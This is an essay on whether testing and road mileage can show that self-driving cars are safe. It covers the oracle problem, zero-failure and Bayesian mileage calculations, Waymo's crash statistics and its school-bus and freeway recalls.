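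Dan Luu gives a better reply in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, a response to the paper *Out of the Tar Pit*. The paper's main objection to testing is that a test of a system in one state reveals "nothing at all" about the system in another. Luu agrees that this is true of an unknowable black box, but says it is false in practice because we can often learn something about nearby states from a test. Testing tools already use this by working out which inputs lead to similar states, or by representing inputs as algebraic symbols so that many can be analysed at once.

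Part of his evidence comes from the seven and a half years he spent designing, verifying and testing processors at a company that relied mainly on tests. He recalls customers finding two bugs in that time. One was a manufacturing fault, and the other was a logical error in the cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. He also cites computer scientist John Regehr's observation about Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random programs. When Csmith finds a program that triggers a bug, engineers shrink that program to a smaller one that still fails, and they often find many other bugs in the process.

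Regehr's observation suggests that failures cluster. If they do, a pass must lower the chance of failure nearby, but perhaps not by much. Suppose 1% of cases fail, and a close neighbour of a failing case fails half the time. A failure should then raise a tester's estimate of the risk for a neighbouring case from 1% to 50%, while a pass should lower it only to about 0.5%. A fault at a single value, such as 17.3, has no cluster, so a pass at a nearby value barely changes the risk. What Regehr saw may also have another explanation. Shrinking a program produces many small, odd programs, and a compiler might fail on some of them for reasons unrelated to the original bug.

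Luu's record with processors is more impressive. Parnas thought hardware was easier to get right because so much of it is repetitive, but Luu considers modern processors far too complicated for anyone to reason about informally. The team ran only a minute fraction of the possible cases, yet it shipped few logical errors. That would be hard to explain if engineers could infer nothing about untested cases from passed tests. This is one man's recollection of one company, and it counts only the bugs that customers noticed, but it is still good evidence that testing can make a very complex system reliable.

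Luu agrees that a system too complex to verify formally will have bugs, and that tests may not find all of them. His experience therefore supports a prediction about how often a processor will fail, but doesn't show whether it can ever fail in a given way. It also applies only partly to cars. Processor designers know the structure of what they are testing, so they can judge which cases are alike, and they have a written definition of what each instruction should do.

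Informal judgement about which cases are alike can be wrong. Luu mentions an allegation that one of Intel's famous processor bugs was missed because engineers did not test something they "knew" was correct.

### Who decides what counts as a pass?

A pass means only that the system's behaviour passed the oracle, the check used to decide whether a run was correct. If the oracle is a bumper switch that registers contact, a car that stops a centimetre from a pedestrian will pass. Building a better oracle means turning an idea of correct behaviour into checks that a run can fail. Groce calls this the *oracle problem*, and Elaine Weyuker drew attention to it in 1982, in a paper about programs whose correct output nobody can easily determine.

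Sifakis points out that engineers can state some driving requirements, such as collision avoidance, in formal logic and check them rigorously for any run, but he warns that other criteria of success may be hard to state exactly. Suppose a car comes up behind a wobbling cyclist on a narrow road. It could follow at walking pace for two kilometres, overtake at the next gap in the traffic, or squeeze past with ten centimetres to spare. If none of these causes a collision, an oracle that checks only for collisions passes all three. An oracle can fail the third only if someone has decided how much room the car must leave, given its speed and how unsteady the cyclist is. Traffic law settles some of these questions, but drivers settle many others by judgement, and nobody has written down the correct response to every combination of circumstances.

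Perception is harder still to specify. *Three Paradigms of Computer Science* (Eden, 2007) gives detecting a particular person's face in any picture as an example of a task that people specify only informally. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels either, so people label pictures by hand, and the oracle can be no more accurate than their labels.

One way around the problem is *differential testing*, in which testers run two systems on the same input and investigate any disagreement. Groce reports that it is widely used for compilers and file systems. His students try it on their search program by comparing its answers with those of a simpler program that checks every entry in turn. They soon find that if the list contains the same entry twice, the programs may report different positions even though both are right. A tester who compared a self-driving car with a good human driver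 would constantly find disagreements like this, since two safe drivers seldom brake at the same moment.

Under Sifakis's *replacement test*, one system can replace another at a task if it succeeds in every case in which the other succeeds, even if it does so differently. But the tester still needs a criterion of success, and therefore an oracle. The test is also strict, because a car that crashed far less often than human drivers would still fail if it mishandled even one situation that they handle.

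Proving a system correct raises the same difficulty, because a proof also needs a statement of what the system should do. Parnas thought a formal proof of the missile-defence software would be meaningless for lack of a specification, even if the program were small enough to prove. Groce's students worry that a specification of anything as complicated as an operating system would itself be too complicated to trust. One of them observes that people can still recognise awful behaviour in a released program and add the missing rule then.

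## How many failure-free miles show that a self-driving system is safe?

A long enough record of ordinary driving can show that a car seldom hits pedestrians, although passing tests can't prove that it never will. Injuries and deaths are easier to recognise as failures than clumsy overtaking, but they are rare, so the record has to be very long.

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − λ, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e<sup>−λn</sup> when λ is small. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and a 5% chance of completing three million. A million failure-free miles is therefore poor evidence that a car fails less often than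 once per million miles.

The *zero-failure rule* applies this reasoning in reverse. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ, engineers need a run so long that a car with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e<sup>−λn</sup> equal to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so *n* is about 3/λ. For 99% confidence, *n* is about 4.6/λ, and for 50%, about 0.7/λ.

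As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

### Aircraft hours and car miles

For a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ failures an hour), the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would take about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would take about 34 years.

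In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The average wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten. For the same failure rate, the zero-failure rule requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing, three times the average wait with a single copy.

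Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.32 years. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight control system, because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

For cars, the best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles). Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which matches their result. They estimated that 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's whole fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in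 autonomous mode.

At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, roughly 270 times as high as a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. Butler and Finelli would have only just classed that rate as "moderate reliability". It is much easier to show by testing that a car is as safe as a human driver than that a flight control system is as safe as its designers intend.

The zero-failure rule gives the minimum distance, 275 million miles, which is enough only if no deaths occur. With one death, the same claim requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Even a car five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing the 275-million-mile test because of at least one death.

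Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive before engineers could measure their failure rate, or show that it is lower than that of human drivers. To measure a rate to within 20%, engineers need to observe about 96 failures. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
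|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances fall quickly when the outcome is more common or the car is much better than a human driver rather than slightly better. Kalra and Paddock still concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

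Driverless Future, a commentary site, objects that their benchmark should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With the site's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, this correction would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a lower rate takes more miles to match.

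### Starting from no knowledge

Someone deciding whether to release a car may care less about limits on λ than about how long the car is likely to go before its first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to answer this question. This approach assigns the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and updates that distribution as evidence arrives.

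Suppose we know nothing about a system beforehand and treat every failure rate as equally likely. After it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, high rates have become much less plausible, and the probability density for λ is *t*₀e<sup>−λt₀</sup>. If we knew λ, the chance of surviving another *t* hours would be e<sup>−λt</sup>. Averaging this over all the possible values of λ gives

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

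After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without failure, an even chance of running another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Likewise, 275 million miles without a death would leave an even chance of a death in the next 275 million, a distance over which human drivers would have about three deaths.

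It's odd to treat every failure rate as equally likely, because nobody thinks a car that kills someone every mile is as plausible as one that kills someone every million miles. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people could object to how they represented ignorance, but replied that a different representation wouldn't close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what a test can show and what a safety-critical system requires. In their example, a team needs a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. To conclude after the test that the system is that reliable, the team would essentially have to believe it before starting.

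### Adding what engineers already know

Before a car starts a road trial, engineers have analysed its design, driven it on tracks and run it in simulation. But they can rarely turn what they learn from this into a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. An assessor might be willing to say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand".

*Conservative Bayesian inference* works with partial statements like this. Infinitely many distributions fit each statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* adapted the method from conventional safety-critical software to self-driving cars. A year later, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also used a version that allows for failures during the trial,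 because AI systems do fail in operation.

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a car's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Her other evidence makes her 90% confident that the rate is no more than 0.1 per 100 million, and she has no opinion about how the remaining 10% is spread over higher rates. The most pessimistic distribution puts the 90% at 0.1 and the 10% just above 1.09, because among cars that are too dangerous, one just over the limit is the most likely to complete the trial without a death.

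She therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good enough. Each mile without a death raises these odds slightly, and after *n* miles they have grown by a factor of e<sup>0.99 × 10⁻⁸ × n</sup>. They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 75 million miles. If she had started 80% confident, she would have needed about 157 million miles, and if she had started at 50%, 297 million, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires.

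*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce road testing to a feasible level if confidence is already relatively high. Much of the case for safety then depends on the source of that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered one possible source, a development method that has always worked before. If we start with no opinion about the method and it has succeeded in all of *n* projects, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight successes in eight projects that are similar enough, and no car maker is likely to have built eight comparable driving systems.

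*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the related objection that the choice of statistics alone does not justify driving fewer miles. Bayesian statistics with a standard uninformative starting distribution gives a smaller mileage requirement than the classical calculation, but a justified reduction has to rest on actual knowledge, for example from earlier vehicle programmes.

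### When miles are worth less than they seem

Both the zero-failure rule and the Bayesian formula assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. A large fleet can violate both assumptions even if it has driven many miles.

Suppose 1,000 of the braking cars that stop well on dry roads and badly on wet ones each drive 100 miles a day in a city where it rains on one day in 100. They crash once every 10,000 miles on wet days and never on dry days, which averages to one crash per million miles. In 30 days the fleet covers 3 million miles, and under the zero-failure rule it should have only a 5% chance of doing so without a crash. But if each day's weather is independent of the last, the chance of 30 dry days in a row is 74%, so the fleet would probably finish without a crash. Its makers would then claim 95% confidence that the cars crash less than once per million miles, even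 though that is their true average rate.

A thousand cars could drive 3 million miles in a month. One car driving at the same rate would take 82 years and would almost certainly meet rain. The thousand cars sample many streets but only one month of weather, so their miles are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent. Its analysis of self-driving cars also does not rely on the possibility that the software has no faults, as an assessment of simpler software can.

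Some engineers have tried to avoid long tests by assuming that programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each command, and each makes an error once in a million runs, two or more should be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Modest tests of each program could then support a claim of extreme reliability for the whole system. Butler and Finelli replied that checking whether the errors are independent would take as long as the test that the assumption was meant to avoid. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and engineers who tested for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

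Experiments with less reliable programs give reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Some streets may be hard in the same way.

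In a mailing-list exchange from December 2025, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but states the assumption it depends on. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes him as saying that the inference requires "invariance in a system and the way it is used", including its surroundings and pattern of driving. Any change to the software also makes the inference doubtful.

### The driverless record to June 2026

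In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that later writers had read their earlier paper as setting fixed numerical limits on what testing can show. They had meant only to calculate how much testing a given claim needs, and to let readers judge whether that much testing was feasible. For cars, the answer has changed a great deal since 2016.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company says they now drive "millions of miles per week". At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

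This disproves their forecast about fleets but not their claim that nobody could collect enough miles before release, since Waymo collected most of its miles after release, by carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many such cars were on the roads.

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and the number of crashes avoided. The counts in this table are calculated from those two figures. Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals below are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and assume that the human crash rate is known exactly.

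| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Luck could not plausibly explain differences this large. A poor comparison could, so the human benchmark matters more than the intervals.

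Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles travelled in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, and leaves out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every qualifying crash in which another road user or object makes contact with the car, whoever was at fault.

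For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers, because the American road safety regulator NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its reductions there look smaller than they are, since human drivers are more likely than Waymo to leave a crash unreported.

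The benchmark doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. That is reasonable for judging how Waymo's cars change the number of crashes on today's streets, but we can't use it to judge whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Newer vehicles seem to explain little of the difference. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

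Empty taxis can't explain much of the drop in injury crashes either. A crash involving an empty taxi can injure fewer people, but the taxi's airbags still go off, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

### A study from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes its analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash occurred, which left 736 crashes.

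Many of these were so minor that a human driver would never have reported them. Until a rule change in 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

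Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the institute cleaned and classified the crash reports itself, although it relied on Waymo for the reports and the mileage.

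Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had begun limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and the sample there was relatively small, so one or two crashes could change the rate a lot. Waymo's later figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. These figures measure a different outcome, so they don't directly contradict the institute's result, but they make it unlikely that Waymo's cars are generally dangerous in Austin.

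The institute's main cautions are about the comparison with human drivers. Around half of all human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, whereas companies risk penalties if they fail to report. Driverless cars also have expensive sensors, so a light knock more easily exceeds the damage threshold. Both differences tend to make Waymo look worse than it is. But the result also depends on the researchers' judgements about what a reasonable person would report, and a stricter or looser standard would have changed the count of 64. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

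### Have the miles settled the question of deaths?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", a category in which its figures imply three crashes.

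If none of those three was fatal, the zero-failure rule would put the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes at 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the American death rate of 1.09. If all three were fatal, the limit would be about 2.9. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for taxis on city streets, since it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely between places. In its benchmarks, the human rate of serious-injury crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

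The fall in serious injuries is still good indirect evidence about deaths, because most things that make a crash less likely to seriously injure someone also make it less likely to kill. It would be surprising if a system had 95% fewer serious crashes but more deaths. An assessor could use this as prior evidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation and so need fewer miles without a death. But the assessor would have to assume that the system's rare serious crashes are not unusually lethal, and three crashes are too few to check that.

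If the cars are much safer than people, more driving should be enough to show it. Suppose their true death rate is a fifth of the 2013 American average. A trial planned for 578 million miles, which the cars pass if there are no more than two deaths, would have an 87% chance of showing that they are better than that average. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet starting from Waymo's June total would reach that distance in about 18 months. If the cars were only 20% better than people, the trial would still need Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet more than 50 years.

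### What a good average predicts

Waymo's record lets us predict crashes in similar use fairly precisely. If its cars keep driving the same mix of streets in the same cities, we should expect roughly seven injury crashes per 10 million miles, compared with 38 for the human benchmark. This is a strong result for a method that critics of testing tend to dismiss, and no one had to list the situations the cars might meet to obtain it.

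The average hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions are 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. A system with a low average crash rate can still have a repeatable fault in one uncommon situation, such as the behaviour around stopped school buses that led Waymo to recall its software.

The miles set only a loose limit on the rate of events rarer than those in the record. If some kind of accident has never happened in 271.3 million miles, the zero-failure rule allows a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be zero, or it could be high enough to cause about 33,000 accidents a year if such cars drove all of the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive annually.

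Waymo's record is weaker evidence of how safe its cars would be in new places. Its current cities get little or no snow, and its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because it has driven only limited distances on them. Even among its current cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ between cities.

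*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much evidence from one area should count in another. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area can replace only about 120 in the new one, even though adverse scenarios are assumed to be less common in the new area (9% of driving, compared with 14% in the old). The exact ratio depends on the numbers chosen, but the example suggests that a company moving to a new city should not expect most of its mileage to count in full.

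Waymo's miles are not evidence that another maker's cars are safe, because those cars have different software, sensors and operating rules. The institute identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company because American rules require them to report their crashes but not the miles they drive.

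## Does fixing each failure as it appears make a system safe?

Waymo kept changing its software while its cars drove those 271.3 million miles, partly to repair faults that had shown up on the road. Most software makers work this way, and the first repairs usually make a product much more reliable. Engineers call this improvement *reliability growth*. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so a team that repairs whatever goes wrong removes those faults early. Later gains come slowly because the remaining faults seldom cause a failure.

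Tony Hoare, a computer scientist known for his work on proving programs correct, compared debugging to swatting the mosquitoes that bite you instead of draining the swamp where they breed, in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). This approach doesn't work against mosquitoes, but it seems to work well for programs. Hoare guessed that software contains vicious bugs that bite immediately and a much larger number of gentle ones that hardly ever bite. Customers use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways from day to day, so they meet nearly all the vicious bugs in their first runs. After that, they report new errors at a much lower and almost constant rate.

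A typical error found at this late stage might not appear again for 5,000 years, even if nobody corrected it. If customers find 100 such errors a year, the program must contain about 500,000, so correcting every error as customers find it would take 1,000 years to reduce the error rate by 20%. Hoare called this extrapolation crude and wanted researchers to check whether real error records show his two kinds of bug.

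### Many faults that each hardly matter

Suppose an automated driving system starts with ten common faults that each cause a failure once every 10,000 miles, and 10,000 rare faults that each cause a failure once every billion miles. Engineers repair each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

| Miles driven | Common faults left | Rare faults left | Average distance between failures |
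|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 990 miles |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9,999 | 100,000 miles |
| 100 million | 0 | 9,048 | 111,000 miles |
| 693 million | 0 | 5,000 | 200,000 miles |

The first 100,000 miles make the system about a hundred times as reliable, while the next 99.9 million improve it by only about 10%. Once the common faults are fixed, the cars have to drive nearly 700 million miles and fail about 5,000 times to double the system's reliability. Any one of the rare faults could go unnoticed for the whole life of a fleet, but together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles.

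Engineers call a large collection of individually rare problems a *long tail*. Self-driving cars face such problems both on the streets and in their own code, and several have led to Waymo recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Another recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily blocked the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Few testers would think to include that sequence of events in a list of scenarios.

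Fixing each fault when it first causes a failure can limit a system's expected failure rate. If a fault causes failures at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* miles is e<sup>−rt</sup>, so it adds *r*e<sup>−rt</sup> to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when *r* = 1/*t*, where it equals about 0.37/*t*. Engineers will probably have removed any fault that causes failures much more often than this, and a fault that causes them much less often adds little. A system that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.37*N*/*t*, however common or rare each fault is.

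Hoare roughly estimated that professionally written programs reach the customer with one to ten errors per thousand lines, so a million-line program might start with 1,000 faults. After 100 million miles of driving, with each fault fixed when it causes a failure, we should expect the program to fail no more than once per 270,000 miles. This guarantee is weak if the failures are serious, and it holds only if engineers recognise every failure, remove its cause completely and add no new faults, while the cars keep driving in the same conditions.

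### When a repair introduces a fault

Suppose the makers of the braking car learn that it crashes on wet roads, and change the controller to brake when the required deceleration reaches 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. From 20 metres per second, the car now brakes 67 metres from the obstacle, and it needs only 50 metres to stop in the wet. But on a dry road it now stops 42 metres short of the obstacle, where the driver of a lorry behind may not expect it to brake. The repair has made a rear-end collision more likely, but the car would still pass every test that checks only whether it hits the obstacle.

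Hoare observed that the error rate often shoots up again when a supplier delivers a new version, and that a change can easily bring back an old bug. Programmers guard against this with *regression testing*, rerunning a standard set of tests after each change, including every test that has caught a bug before. But he cited a report that such tests execute less than 30% of the code.

Once only rare faults remain, repairs may do more harm than good. In the example above, the cars reveal 952 rare faults in their first 100 million miles. Suppose the company releases all the repairs together, and each repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure once per million miles. The release would add nine or ten new faults. Together, these would cause slightly more failures than the 9,048 rare faults still in the program, so the failure rate would almost double.

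Engineers would find most of the new faults within a few million miles, but only after each had caused a failure. Hoare concluded that, after a certain stage, supplier and customer are both better off leaving such errors alone. That advice is sensible for a word processor but hard to follow when the error could kill someone.

Even a harmless change weakens the evidence from earlier driving, because the cars that drove those miles were running a different program. Engineers can count the old miles only if they can argue that the change made nothing worse, and they need to be very sure. Suppose the old version had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and engineers are 99% confident that an update is harmless but see a 1% chance that it makes fatal crashes 100 times as frequent. The expected rate for the new version is then about two per 100 million miles, double the old rate.

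A change that bad would soon show up in a large fleet. One that drives 4 million miles a week would have about four fatal crashes in the first week. An update that only doubled the rate would take much longer to notice. The fleet would average one fatal crash every 12.5 weeks instead of every 25, and the company might well have changed the software again before anyone could tell the difference.

Waymo could reply that its record already covers many versions of its software, so it is evidence about how the company makes and checks that software as well as about its cars. Hoare likewise thought the real value of tests is to reveal weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who write the code. If Waymo keeps working as it has, its record should predict how well its cars will do on average under future versions, including some bad ones, but it can't predict whether the next version will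 be bad.

### The school-bus recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two requirements first conflicted after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Each part might have looked correct on its own, as with the steering fault in the Urban Challenge.

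Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on. The same day, a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

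Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing that such incidents had become more frequent. The company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police or school-district citations related to the fault, but no collisions. Crash statistics alone would not have revealed the fault, even though the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles with the new software.

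Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district in Texas told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December, two weeks after the company finished the repair (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times students got on and off buses, until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

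On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

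The NTSB's report is preliminary and does not give a probable cause, but this failure looks different from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Repairing the August fault perfectly would not have prevented that. Engineers who tested only the software on the car would also have missed it, because the remote agent is part of the system.

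In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

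Eight months without a citation is encouraging, since Waymo had received 12 in about seven weeks the previous autumn. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a person or camera catches it and someone follows up. The number of citations also doesn't give a failure rate. Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 correct stops in a row would be enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. To claim this, Waymo would have to count the stopped buses its cars encountered and check what the cars did each time.

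### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo has had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

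On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone in California. The next day, one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then recalled its cars again over closed freeway lanes, while it was still working on a repair. That month's recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

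Waymo's engineers may have correctly repaired every fault they found, but the same kind of incident can happen again from a different cause. A car can enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the zone or because it gives too much weight to avoiding another hazard, and the June recall mentions both causes. Passing a stopped school bus also has at least two causes, if the remote agent's mistake counts as one. To predict that an incident won't recur, engineers would need to know all the ways it can happen, and past incidents show only some of them.

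### Who pays for the lesson?

When engineers look for faults on public roads, other people share the risk without having agreed to it, whereas on a test track the engineers and their employer bear most of the consequences. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

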